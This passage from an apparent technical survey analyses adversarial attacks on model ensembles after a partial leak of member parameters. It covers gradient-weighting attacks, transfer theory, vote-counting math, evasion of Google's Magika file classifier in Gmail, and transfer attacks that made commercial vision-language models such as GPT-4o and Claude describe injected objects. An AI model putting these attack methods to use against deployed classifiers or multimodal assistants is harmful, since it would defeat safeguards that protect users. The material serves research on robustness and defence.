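The gap between the earlier estimates and MORA's results varied widely. For eight DVERGE members, the earlier estimate of 59.63% accuracy was only about 4 points too high. For three ADP members that vote, Yu and colleagues' rerun of the original kind of test gave 41.62%, while MORA reduced accuracy to 0.29%. The perturbation budget in these tests is less than a third of the usual 8/255. At 0.03, which is close to the usual budget, none of these ensembles stayed above 5%. DVERGE did much better when combined with adversarial training, which trains members on attacks against themselves. Three such members that average probabilities kept 42.65% accuracy at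 0.03, and AutoAttack had already found nearly the same figure.

Reweighting accounts for only part of MORA's advantage. Against three ADP members with averaged probabilities, PGD with momentum left 5.98% accuracy. Stopping as soon as the ensemble misclassified the input and shrinking the step size lowered this to 4.14%. Using the members' own logits lowered it to 0.69%, and rescaling and reweighting those logits lowered it only slightly further, to 0.63%. Reweighting helped much more against votes, lowering accuracy from 21.08% to 12.88% for five GAL members. When the system averaged logits, AutoAttack came within one percentage point of MORA on all twelve ensembles. This suggests that probabilities and votes had hindered AutoAttack more than conflict between the members had.

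In all these tests, the attacker knew every member. After a partial leak, the attacker can compute D only for the known members, and dropping a member once it is wrong, as MORA does, becomes a weakness. Suppose a system averages the logits of five members, and the two hidden ones each have a lead of 2 after the attack. The three known members must then have an average lead below −1.33 for the combined answer to be wrong, so barely fooling each of them leaves the combined answer right. The attacker would probably do better to lower the lead at which a member is dropped, or to average the losses, which keeps pushing members that are already wrong.

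### Mixing transformers and convolutional networks

An attack is harder to balance across members that work in different ways. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to set how strongly each patch influences the others. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found that attacks often fail to transfer between the two. On CIFAR-10, attacks on a large CNN fooled a large transformer 13.7% of the time, and attacks on the transformer fooled the CNN 44.7% of the time.

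Their self-attention blended gradient attack, SAGA, takes PGD-like steps along the sign of

G = Σ αₖ · ∇Lₖ + Σ αᵥ · φᵥ ⊙ ∇Lᵥ

The first sum covers the CNNs and the second covers the transformers. The α values are fixed weights, and ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. The term φᵥ estimates how much each part of the image influences transformer v. To compute it, the attacker adds up the attention weights of each layer, mixes in an identity matrix for the connections that bypass attention, multiplies the results across all layers, and then multiplies by the image.

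Attention weights and colour values are never negative, so φᵥ cannot reverse the sign of any value in the transformer's gradient. Because the step uses only signs, φᵥ would change almost nothing in an attack on a transformer alone. In a mixed ensemble, it determines where the transformer's gradient outweighs the CNN's, which is mainly in bright areas that the transformer attends to.

The attack's success depended heavily on the weights α. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the CNN's accuracy fell to 0.1% but the transformer's stayed at 94.9%. Mahmood and colleagues had to weight the transformer at 0.9998 and the CNN at 0.0002 to bring their accuracies down to 27.3% and 24.7%. When they replaced the CNN with a ResNet-164, weights of 0.01 for the transformer and 0.99 for the ResNet worked better. The attacker therefore has to tune the weights for each pair of members, although scaling the gradients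 to the same length would probably make much of this tuning unnecessary.

The system in these experiments picks one of its two members at random for each image, so the attack's success rate is the average of its success rates against the two members. SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 91.8% on ImageNet. However, the accuracies Mahmood and colleagues list for the individual ImageNet members imply a success rate of about 87% on that dataset.

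The transfer results also show roughly how much an attacker would gain from knowing only one member's parameters. On ImageNet, an attack on the transformer alone would succeed about 63% of the time, so knowing the second member's parameters as well would help the attacker a great deal. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the transformer alone would succeed about 70% of the time, nearly as often as an attack on both members, while an attack on the CNN alone would succeed about 57% of the time. A company using this CIFAR-10 system should therefore guard the transformer's parameters more closely than the CNN's.

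*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) extends SAGA to spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses, and adds an attack that averages gradients over a defence's random changes to the input. In *Pelta* (2023), the attacker has to run SAGA with some of the transformer's gradients hidden.

### Aiming beyond the known members

Fooling all the known members may not be enough to fool a hidden one. An attack can overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the known members that no other model shares. Xiong and colleagues saw this with plain averaging, where the images fooled other models less often as the number of steps increased.

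Their remedy, the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE), adds an inner loop to each step. It first computes the average gradient ḡ at the current image x. It then makes a trial copy x̃ and moves it several times, each time using one randomly chosen member k and the corrected gradient

g̃ = ∇Lₖ(x̃) − [∇Lₖ(x) − ḡ]

The bracketed term is the difference between member k's gradient and the average gradient at the starting point. On the first move x̃ equals x, so g̃ is the average. On later moves, g̃ also includes the change in member k's gradient since the starting point, but not that member's usual bias. The attack then moves the real image one step in the direction accumulated over the trial moves.

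Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE by attacking three known ImageNet networks and trying the resulting images on a fourth, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Compared with plain averaging, SVRE raised success on the fourth network from 62.83% to 79.02% with a basic iterative attack, but only from 97.08% to 98.35% with the strongest of their other techniques. With four known networks and adversarially trained targets, it raised the basic attack's success from 22.43% to 34.05%. SVRE needed nine times as many gradient computations, but plain averaging still did worse when given the same number. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) also compared the two with equal computation, for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, and found no improvement from SVRE.

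Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, started from a different approximation. For each possible target i, let xᵢ* be the nearest image at which an attack on it works best. Near that point, the attack on image x falls short of the best result by about

½ (x − xᵢ*)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − xᵢ*)

where Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves. The average shortfall is small if the loss is flat and x lies close to every model's best point. Chen and colleagues call such an image a common weakness. Their argument treats curvature and distance as uncorrelated, which is an assumption.

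Their common-weakness attack (CWA) pursues both properties. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes a small step backwards, which makes the image slightly less adversarial for the averaged logits. An attack that has to succeed from this worse position tends to end up in a wide region, where a small difference between two models matters less.
2. From there, it takes a small step against each known member in turn, after scaling that member's gradient to a standard length. Since each gradient depends on where the previous steps led, the combined movement favours directions on which the members agree.
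3. It uses the total movement, with momentum, as the direction for the real step.

Chen and colleagues used six known image classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, and tested CWA on 31 others. Against the strongest defences, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than a momentum attack on averaged logits. The advantage was larger when a target resembled one of the known members, because in plain averaging the other members outweigh the similar one. CWA takes about twice as much computation per round, but it was also ahead when Chen and colleagues compared attacks at different numbers of rounds. In object detection, they optimised a single patch against two known detectors and pasted it digitally into the test images. The patch reduced average precision to 9.85% across eight detectors, including those two, compared with 31.48% for a patch optimised on averaged losses.

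Neither method reliably beats averaging when the known members include both transformers and CNNs. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares seven attacks in that setting on ImageNet. The table gives their average success rates (%) on nine transformers and eight CNNs, using a basic iterative attack without momentum.

| Attack | What it adds to plain averaging | Transformers | CNNs |
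|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | 20.3 | 27.6 |
| SVRE | corrects each member's gradient towards the average | 18.9 | 32.4 |
| CWA | looks for flat regions near every member's best point | 30.5 | 21.3 |
| AdaEA | adjusts members' contributions and filters out conflicting directions | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| SMER | attacks members one at a time and learns their weights | 32.6 | 38.7 |
| CSA | adds versions of a model saved during its training | 32.9 | 42.3 |
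| NAMEA | adds gradients from image areas that a member neglects | 46.7 | 51.0 |

SVRE did worse than averaging on transformers, and CWA did worse on CNNs. With momentum, CWA was one point better than averaging on transformers and two points worse on CNNs. Zou and colleagues invented NAMEA, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods. The ranking also doesn't account for what a thief would have, since CSA needs versions of the model saved during training, which someone who copied only the finished file would lack.

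NAMEA builds on the observation that a transformer often uses the parts of an image that a CNN ignores. It first computes a gradient on the known member in the normal way. It then replaces the area most important to that member with random noise, computes a second gradient from the resulting image, and adds it to the first only outside the replaced area. The attack therefore also changes parts of the image that matter little to the known member but may matter to a hidden one.

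*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) refines the search for flat regions by requiring both the loss and its gradient to vary little nearby. When it averaged the logits of two known networks, its attack had the highest success rate for all six pairs tested, including against adversarially trained targets.

Several attacks keep the weighted sum of losses but set the weights differently. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, generates many random sets of weights and keeps a varied selection, because the attacker cannot query the target to learn which set works best. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) resets the weights according to how fast the attack is progressing on each known model.

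*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives less weight to detectors on which the attack is doing badly, so that they don't dominate the sum. This is the opposite of attacking the least-fooled member. It may help if one known detector is unusually hard to fool and unlike the target, but it could weaken the attack if the target resembles that detector.

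A better method can help an attacker more than additional models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attacked leading multimodal models using public image encoders, so strictly m was zero. Its success rate was 81.4% with three encoders and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. An earlier method, FOA-Attack, reached 46.2% with three. A company that tests its ensemble against an older attack with three known members may therefore underestimate a thief who has one member and a newer attack.

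## Why attacks on known members also fool hidden ones

A joint attack uses only the known members' parameters, yet the images it produces often fool hidden members too. The simplest explanation is that networks trained for the same task have partly similar input gradients, so a change to the image that raises one network's loss tends to raise another's. The degree of similarity determines how much the attacker gains from learning each additional member's parameters, and it limits how well the attack transfers to hidden members, however many members are known.

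### Overlapping gradients

Let h be a hidden member with loss L_h and gradient g_h at the input x. For a small change δ,

L_h(x + δ) ≈ L_h(x) + δᵀg_h

An attacker who knew g_h and had an ℓ₂ budget of ε would step straight along it and raise the loss by ε‖g_h‖. An attacker with m known members steps along their mean gradient ḡ instead, so δ = ε · ḡ/‖ḡ‖, and the hidden member's loss rises by about

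ε · ‖g_h‖ · cos(ḡ, g_h)

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived how well an attack on a single known model transfers to a hidden one. The cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients is approximately the fraction of the white-box damage that the attacker still achieves without the hidden model's parameters.

To see how the cosine depends on m, suppose that all the gradients, including the hidden one, have length G and that every pair has cosine ρ. The dot product of ḡ and g_h is then an average of m terms that all equal ρG², so it is ρG² too. The squared length of ḡ is

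‖ḡ‖² = (1/m²) · [mG² + m(m − 1)ρG²] = G² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos(ḡ, g_h) = ρ · √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

which tends to √ρ as m grows.

| Pairwise cosine ρ | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 16 | m = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

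Each gradient behaves like the sum of a part that all members share, of length √ρ · G, and a private part. Averaging the known gradients keeps the shared part, while their private parts gradually cancel. The cosine cannot exceed √ρ because the hidden member's private part appears in none of the known gradients. With ρ = 0.25, one known member is enough to reach half of this maximum. With ρ = 0.04, one known member does little damage, but four do almost twice as much and 16 about three times as much.

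Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker uses only the signs of ḡ, so transfer depends on how often they match the signs of g_h, weighted by the size of each value in g_h. This can make transfer asymmetric. The two three-input members from earlier, with weights (2, −1, 3) and (1, 2, 2), have a cosine of 0.53 in both directions. But the ℓ∞ attack on member 2 does 67% as much damage to member 1 as a white-box attack would, while the attack on member 1 does only 20% as much damage to member 2.

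### Alignment in experiments

Demontis and colleagues tested this account on handwritten 8s and 9s, using linear classifiers, kernel methods, small neural networks and random forests. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate, the model they attacked directly, on a separate 5,900. Transferred attacks came significantly closer to the damage of a white-box attack, in the statistical sense, when the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients was higher. Attacks on surrogates trained on a fifth as many images transferred about as well.

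Computing the cosine takes one gradient from each model and doesn't require running an attack. An outsider can't do this for a hidden model, but a company that holds all n members can check every pair before any of them leaks. To cover attackers who use models from outside the ensemble, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing attacks from at least one model that resembles the target internally and at least one that doesn't, but it reports no experiments.

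Transfer also depends on how much the surrogate's loss varies between training runs. Demontis and colleagues retrained surrogates on ten different training sets and measured the variance of the loss at each attack point. Surrogates with high variance transferred worse, because the attack had found a peak in the loss specific to one training run. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduces this variance. It also reduces the size of the gradient, ‖g_h‖, which makes a model harder to fool. A strongly regularised ensemble member therefore resists attacks better while it is hidden, but probably makes a better surrogate once its parameters leak.

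The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but not remove any. The exception was the random forest, which is itself an ensemble of decision trees. With the handwritten digits, small ℓ₂ attacks fooled it easily because they changed almost every pixel, and some trees relied on tiny thresholds, such as whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the apps, the attack changed so few features that it was unlikely to affect every tree.

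### Where the linear picture fails

The formula uses gradients at the original image, but PGD soon moves away from that image. If the known members' losses curve differently from the hidden member's, later steps exploit peculiarities of the known members. Xiong and colleagues saw this effect when running more steps made attacks transfer less well. Chen and colleagues therefore added curvature and the distance to each model's best attack point to their explanation of transfer.

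The formula also fails under gradient masking, for instance when a hidden member is so confident that its gradient is almost zero. An attack crafted on a smoother known member can then work better against the hidden member than a white-box attack does. Demontis and colleagues observed this in poisoning attacks, which tamper with training data, and noted that earlier work had found it for adversarial examples too.

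A higher loss doesn't guarantee that the model will choose a particular wrong class. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes attacks built on four of five image classifiers and tested on the fifth, with each classifier hidden in turn. Attacks meant to cause any error could transfer almost perfectly, but those that took a single gradient step towards a chosen class transferred no better from four models than from one.

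The linear account provides a check on a joint attack. If the known members' gradients have equal lengths and their average cosine with g_h is positive, the mean gradient's cosine with g_h is at least that average. A joint attack should therefore do at least as well as an attack on a typical single member. Abdelnabi and Fritz's joint attack did less damage than an attack on one network, so it fails this check unless that network was unusually close to the hidden one.

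### A statistical theory of transfer

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* treats the known and hidden models as random draws from one distribution of trained networks. Let L_P(z) be the average loss on an attacked image z over the whole distribution, and let z* be the image within the budget for which this average is highest. The transferability error of z is

TE(z) = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

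The attacker cannot compute L_P, so it maximises the average loss over N known models instead. TE measures how much less damage the attack does as a result.

For the squared loss (f(x) − y)², the error splits up as follows, where f̄(x) is the average prediction:

TE(z) = L_P(z*) − (f̄(x) − y)² − Var f(x)

The paper calls the squared term "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity", and recommends that attackers use models that are both strong and diverse. But the average loss can rise while fewer models are fooled. Suppose the correct label is +1 and the sign of the output decides the class. If two models both output −2, both are wrong and their average loss is 9. If one outputs 0.1 and the other −4.1, the average prediction is still −2 and the average loss rises to 13.41, but the first model is now right.

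Diversity also contributed little in the paper's experiments, which used 54 small networks to attack a ResNet-18. Success rose consistently as the attack used more models, up to 18. But the variance was only about a tenth of the loss in one set of tests, and about a hundredth of the vulnerability term when the number of models varied on CIFAR-10.

The paper also proves an upper bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

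TE(z) ≤ 4R + √[(18γβ²/N) · ln(2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ)]

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). R measures how closely one image could make the N models' losses match a random pattern of pluses and minuses. For fully connected networks, the paper's limit on R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows with the size of the weights. H measures how strongly the models depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent. More known models therefore tighten the bound, unless ln H grows as fast as N.

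The bound is far too loose to estimate the damage from a leak. For independent models, a loss between 0 and 1, α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about √(170/N). Since TE cannot exceed 1, the bound excludes no possible value until the attacker has at least 171 models.

The proof's assumptions also fit some ensembles better than others. The loss must have a maximum, so the usual cross-entropy loss has to be capped. Known and hidden models must come from the same distribution, although the paper extends the proof to a broad distribution of accurate models with different designs. Assuming a shared distribution is reasonable if the members differ only in their random starting weights and the leak is random, but much less so if the company trained the members together to be different or a thief chose which one to steal.

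Even a transferability error of zero would not give the attacker white-box power over a hidden member, because z* is the best image against the distribution as a whole and not necessarily against that member. In the linear account, this limit corresponds to the ceiling of √ρ.

### How success grows with the number of models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured transfer with far more models than earlier work. They collected 64 public image classifiers and drew random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. With each set they ran a joint attack on 100 photographs, aiming at a chosen class (cat, car, ship, deer or bird) with ε = 8/255. The attack combined Chen and colleagues' common-weakness method with random changes to the image's frequencies. They then tested the images on seven other classifiers and found that the success rate roughly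 followed

success = α · log T + C

where T is the number of attacked models. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, and C varied with the chosen class and other settings.

Under this rule, each doubling of the number of models adds the same number of percentage points to the attack's success rate, so going from one model to two helps as much as going from 32 to 64. Adding models raised the success rate by more than 30 points against ordinary classifiers and against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the gain was more than 20 points.

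Success can't grow logarithmically forever, but it can do so over this range and level off later. In the linear account with ρ = 0.04, for example, the cosine rises by 0.015 to 0.026 with each doubling from 1 to 64 models and flattens only after that. Liu and colleagues also prove that the gap in loss between the best image for T models and the best image for all models shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that models are drawn independently, which they point out isn't true of public classifiers, so only the measurements support the logarithmic rule.

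When T was small, the results varied widely depending on which models were drawn. The number of known members is also usually small after a leak.

Plain averaging lost much of the benefit of extra models. As the number of models (T) increased towards 30, their gradients increasingly cancelled out, and attack success grew more slowly than with methods designed to reduce this cancellation.

When Liu and colleagues counted any error as a success, the success rate reached 100% so quickly that they had to lower the budget to 2/255 to see a trend. A small cosine can therefore be enough to fool a hidden member. At a cosine of 0.25, the attacker needs about four times the white-box budget, which may still be very small for an undefended network.

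Public classifiers often share training data and class labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that this overlap makes published transfer rates overstate how well an outsider's attacks would work. They collected about two million images online and trained substitutes on them. Attacks built on substitutes trained on only two classes lowered the accuracy of standard ImageNet models by 10.7% to 20.5% on average, depending on the attack. Members of one ensemble, however, have the same classes and usually the same training data, so the higher published rates are the better guide after a partial leak.

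### A file classifier in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, studied Magika, a Google neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to send attachments to specialised malware scanners, so a malicious PDF that it misidentified could miss the PDF scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and the perturbation budget is the number of bytes the attacker changes.

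Google had published the Magika weights that Gmail used. An attacker with these weights could fool Magika about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues altered a malicious PDF, removed its file extension, and got it through Gmail to their own account.

The target was then retrained from a different random start, and its new weights were hidden from the attacker. The attacker still had the architecture, the training code and similar data. Someone who has stolen one member of an ensemble and attacks another trained the same way is in much the same position. When the attacker trained one substitute model and crafted attacks against it, changing ten bytes fooled the target 35% of the time. As the attacker trained more substitutes and attacked them jointly, the success rate approached that of a white-box attack.

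Giving the hidden model a different architecture reduced transfer, but using a varied set of substitutes restored much of it. Nasr and colleagues also fine-tuned the public model so that its gradients differed from the private model's. This weakened attacks that used only the public model, but attacks recovered when the attacker trained more substitutes in the same way. Both results fit the linear account, in which a lower ρ reduces transfer and a larger m restores part of it.

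A secret key protected the network much better. Before the network reads a file, the defended version puts each block of 16 bytes through one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Substitutes trained with other keys receive differently scrambled bytes, so their gradients probably have little in common with the target's. If ρ is close to zero, even many substitutes help the attacker little. An attacker with 512 substitutes succeeded only about 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Google has deployed this version in Gmail, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has both the weights and the key.

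### Proprietary vision-language models

A hidden member may also be a commercial model that the company uses through an interface. Liu and colleagues attacked six such models using 12 public CLIP encoders, networks that represent images and text in one shared space. They altered each photograph so that its representation moved closer to that of a picture of a chosen object. They then asked each commercial model to describe the photograph and counted a success if the description mentioned the object. The table shows success rates in percent.

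| Model | Five objects, ε = 8/255 | Five objects, ε = 16/255 | Car only, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 85.6 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8 | 85.8 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0 | 73.2 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6 | 77.8 | 50 |
| Hunyuan | 46.8 | 84.2 | 53 |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 57.8 | 86.4 | 54 |

Transfer was substantial but depended heavily on the budget and the object. This way of counting is lenient, because an answer that mentions the object counts as a success even if it also remarks that the image looks noisy or altered. When Liu and colleagues excluded such answers, the success rate at 8/255 was still above 30% for most objects. These models date from 2024, but *One Attack to Fool Them All* describes an attack that also worked on newer ones.

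By contrast, Seip and Hein's altered product pictures had almost no effect on two proprietary models, probably in large part because the two attacks had different targets. Liu and colleagues pushed the whole image towards the features of a cat or a ship, which any model that recognises these objects must represent in some way. As they attacked more models together, the perturbations began to resemble the object. Seip and Hein instead optimised attention scores inside the language model, which can differ greatly between separately trained models, and they controlled only one small picture on the screen. A proprietary member may therefore add some protection against attacks on a model's internal workings, but much less against attacks that imitate an object.

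### Refining the attack with queries

An attacker who can also submit inputs to the live system can test how the hidden members respond. The easiest approach is to make several images from the known members, using different weights or starting points, and submit them until one works. If each image had a 35% chance of working and the outcomes were independent, at least one of five would work 88% of the time. But images made from the same known members tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower.

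Queries can also improve the direction of the attack. Suppose four known members have pairwise cosines of 0.25. The hidden member has a cosine of 0.25 with three of them but 0.8 with the fourth, perhaps because those two share an architecture. The mean gradient then has a cosine of 0.59 with the hidden one. To find out which known member is closest, the attacker takes a small step σ along each known gradient's direction uₖ and compares the losses:

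[L_h(x + σuₖ) − L_h(x)] / σ ≈ uₖᵀg_h

If the system returns precise probabilities, the attacker can find the best combination of the four known members' gradients with five queries, one for x and one for each known member. This combination gives 87% of the weight to the closest member and raises the cosine to 0.80. Without any known members, estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image this way would take 3,073 queries. If the hidden member were equally similar to all four, the mean would already be the best combination and these queries would not help.

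This example assumes that the hidden member answers alone. If the system averages the probabilities of n members, the attacker can subtract the known members' contributions:

average of the hidden members = [n · F(x) − Σ Fₖ(x)] / (n − m)

where the sum covers the known members. Suppose a five-member system gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and the three known members give it 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The two hidden members must then average 0.9, so the attack has barely affected them. The attacker can repeat this after every change to the image and, in effect, query the hidden members directly. If the system returns only a class label, the attacker learns much less from each query.

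An attacker can still infer a secret setting from a target's labels, as Nasr and colleagues found in another test with Magika. The target read three segments of each file, and they secretly shifted the position of each segment by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker could train substitutes with random shifts and attack them jointly, which raised the success rate above 90% with up to 4,096 substitutes. A better-informed attacker first sent probe files with shifted contents and recorded which file types the target reported. This narrowed down the likely shifts, so the attacker could use less computing power by training substitutes for those alone. The attack still took more computing power than one on a target without secret shifts.

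## Ensemble size and the rule for combining answers

If a system combines the answers of all its members, an attacker may be able to change the result without fooling any hidden member, because the known members' wrong answers also count. Transfer to the hidden members then matters less, and it helps the attacker to raise the known members' scores for the wrong class as far as possible. The size of this effect depends on the combining rule and the number of members.

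### How one member can outvote four

Take five members and two classes. A member's lead is, as before, its logit for the correct class minus its logit for the wrong one. The attacker knows one member and pushes its lead down to −25, while the four hidden members keep leads of 5. If the system averages logits, the combined lead is

(4 × 5 − 25)/5 = −1

so the answer is wrong although four of the five members are right. This rule puts no limit on a member's influence. The members with the steepest gradients have the most power over the average, because an attack can move their leads furthest, and they also tend to be the easiest to fool.

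Averaging probabilities does limit the known member's influence, since a probability cannot fall below 0. Each hidden member gives the correct class a probability of 0.993 and the known member gives it practically 0, so the average is 4 × 0.993/5 = 0.79 and the ensemble answers correctly. Pushing the known member's lead from −5 to −25 lowers this average by only about 0.001. In general, if m of the n members give the correct class zero probability, that class wins only if the hidden members' average probability for it exceeds n/(2(n − m)). With five members, this threshold is 0.625 for m = 1 and 0.83 for m = 2. For m = 3 it is 1.25, which is above 1, so the correct class cannot win.

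A vote also limits the known member, which loses four to one. Which limit protects the system better depends on how confident the members are:

| Known members | Hidden members | Average lead | Average probability of correct class | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with lead −25 | 4 with lead 5 | −1 (wrong) | 0.79 (right) | 4 of 5 (right) |
| 2 with lead −5 | 3 with lead 1.4 | −1.16 (wrong) | 0.48 (wrong) | 3 of 5 (right) |
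| 3 with lead −0.5 | 2 with lead 5 | 1.7 (right) | 0.62 (right) | 2 of 5 (wrong) |

When the attacker knows two of the five members, the three hidden members give the right answer with low confidence. A majority vote is still correct because it doesn't count confidence, but both averages do, and they come out wrong. When the attacker knows three members, the attack barely fools each of them. That is enough to make the vote wrong, but both averages are correct because the two hidden members are confident in the right answer.

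Voting is the only one of these rules that guarantees a correct answer whenever more than half of the members are right, so it suits a company that expects an attacker to learn the parameters of one or two members out of five. Averaging probabilities may do better against an attacker who knows the parameters of most members but has a small perturbation budget. When members vote among more than two classes, the attacker also has to steer them towards the same wrong class, because wrong votes for different classes don't add up.

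### Counting votes after a leak

A simple model shows how the number of members affects a vote. The attacker knows three members and fools all of them. The same image fools each hidden member with probability t, independently of the others. With nine members, the attack needs five wrong votes, so it has to fool at least two of the six hidden members. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − t)⁶ − 6t(1 − t)⁵

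For t = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.5314 − 0.3543, or about 0.11. The table gives the attack's chance of success for other sizes.

| Members n | Hidden members it must fool | t = 0.1 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 2 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 5 of 12 | 0.004 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 31 | 13 of 28 | under 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

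As n grows, the share of hidden members that the attack must fool rises from a third at n = 9 towards a half. If t is far below that share, a few extra members almost eliminate the risk. If t is 0.4, the attack still succeeds on 30% of images with 31 members. If t is above one half, extra members do not help, and the attack almost always succeeds against a very large ensemble.

Measured values of t cover much of this range. Nasr and colleagues fooled a retrained file classifier 35% of the time with a single substitute, while t was around 0.1 or lower for the networks that Abdelnabi and Fritz trained to resist transfer. Lowering t from 0.4 to 0.1 helps a nine-member ensemble more than adding 22 members does.

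The table also makes large ensembles look more robust than they are, because it holds m at three. If a break-in exposes a third of the members regardless of ensemble size, then at t = 0.4 an ensemble of nine with three known members loses 77% of the time, and an ensemble of 15 with five known members loses 83% of the time. When a fixed share f of a very large ensemble leaks, the attack almost always succeeds once t exceeds (½ − f)/(1 − f), which is 0.375 if a fifth of the members leak and 0.25 if a third do.

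### When hidden members fail together

An attack that transfers exploits something the members have in common, so it tends to fool several hidden members on the same image or none of them. Suppose that with probability r the hidden members all behave alike, so that the image fools either all of them (with probability t) or none. Otherwise they behave independently. The number r is then the correlation between any two hidden members' failures, and the attack succeeds with probability

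r · t + (1 − r) · P

where P is the result for independent members. With three known members and t = 0.1, this gives:

| Members n | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.107 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| 31 | under 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.050 |

At r = 0.2, increasing the ensemble from 9 to 15 members lowers the attack's success rate from 11% to 2.3%, but adding another 16 lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points. The rate cannot fall below r · t, which is 2% here, however many members are added.

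Some images are easier to attack than others, so real failures don't divide cleanly into shared and independent ones. Suppose each image has its own value of t, and the hidden members fail independently on any given image. As n grows, the attack's success rate approaches the share of images whose t is above one half. Adding members corrects errors only on the remaining images.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves bounds for a majority vote that don't depend on how the correlation arises. If an attack fools each of n members with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and the correlation between any two members' failures is at most r, the vote is wrong with probability at most

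V / (V + n(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)

For p = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the bound is 14% with nine members and 11% with 31, and it never falls below 10%. For fully independent members, the paper proves a different bound, (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. This decline can still be slow. At p = 0.4, the bound falls below 1% only with more than 200 members.

Neither theorem applies directly to a leak, because p is close to 1 for a known member. But the argument behind the first theorem also works for the hidden members alone. With 15 members, three of them known and fooled, t = 0.1 and r = 0.2, it shows that the attack succeeds at most 19% of the time. The simple model gave 2.3%, so a defender who knows only the correlation, and not how the failures are distributed over images, has to allow for a much higher success rate.

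### Larger ensembles in experiments

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, asked whether a defender with more computing power should use it for one large network or several smaller ones. They built ensembles of two and four wide residual networks, a type of CNN, for CIFAR-10 and averaged the members' probabilities. They adversarially trained each ensemble as if it were one network, attacking the whole ensemble with seven gradient steps in each round and training all its members on the result. For comparison, they tested a single network widened to have about as many parameters as the ensemble of two, and an ensemble of two networks they had adversarially trained separately.

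The attacker knew every member and had a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No attack | 20 steps of PGD | 500 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95 | 9 | 4 |
| Two ordinary networks | 95 | 38 | 2 |
| One adversarially trained network | 84 | 45 | 44 |
| One adversarially trained network of double size | 85 | 47 | 47 |
| Two networks trained separately | – | – | 47 |
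| Two networks trained together | 87 | 52 | 52 |

With the same number of parameters, two networks trained together were five percentage points more robust than one large network. Two separately trained networks were no better than the large one, so the gain came from training the members together. The ordinary pair appeared to be 38% robust after 20 attack steps, but another 480 steps removed nearly all of that robustness. A short attack would have overstated the ensemble's robustness, because the ensemble mostly just slowed the attacker down.

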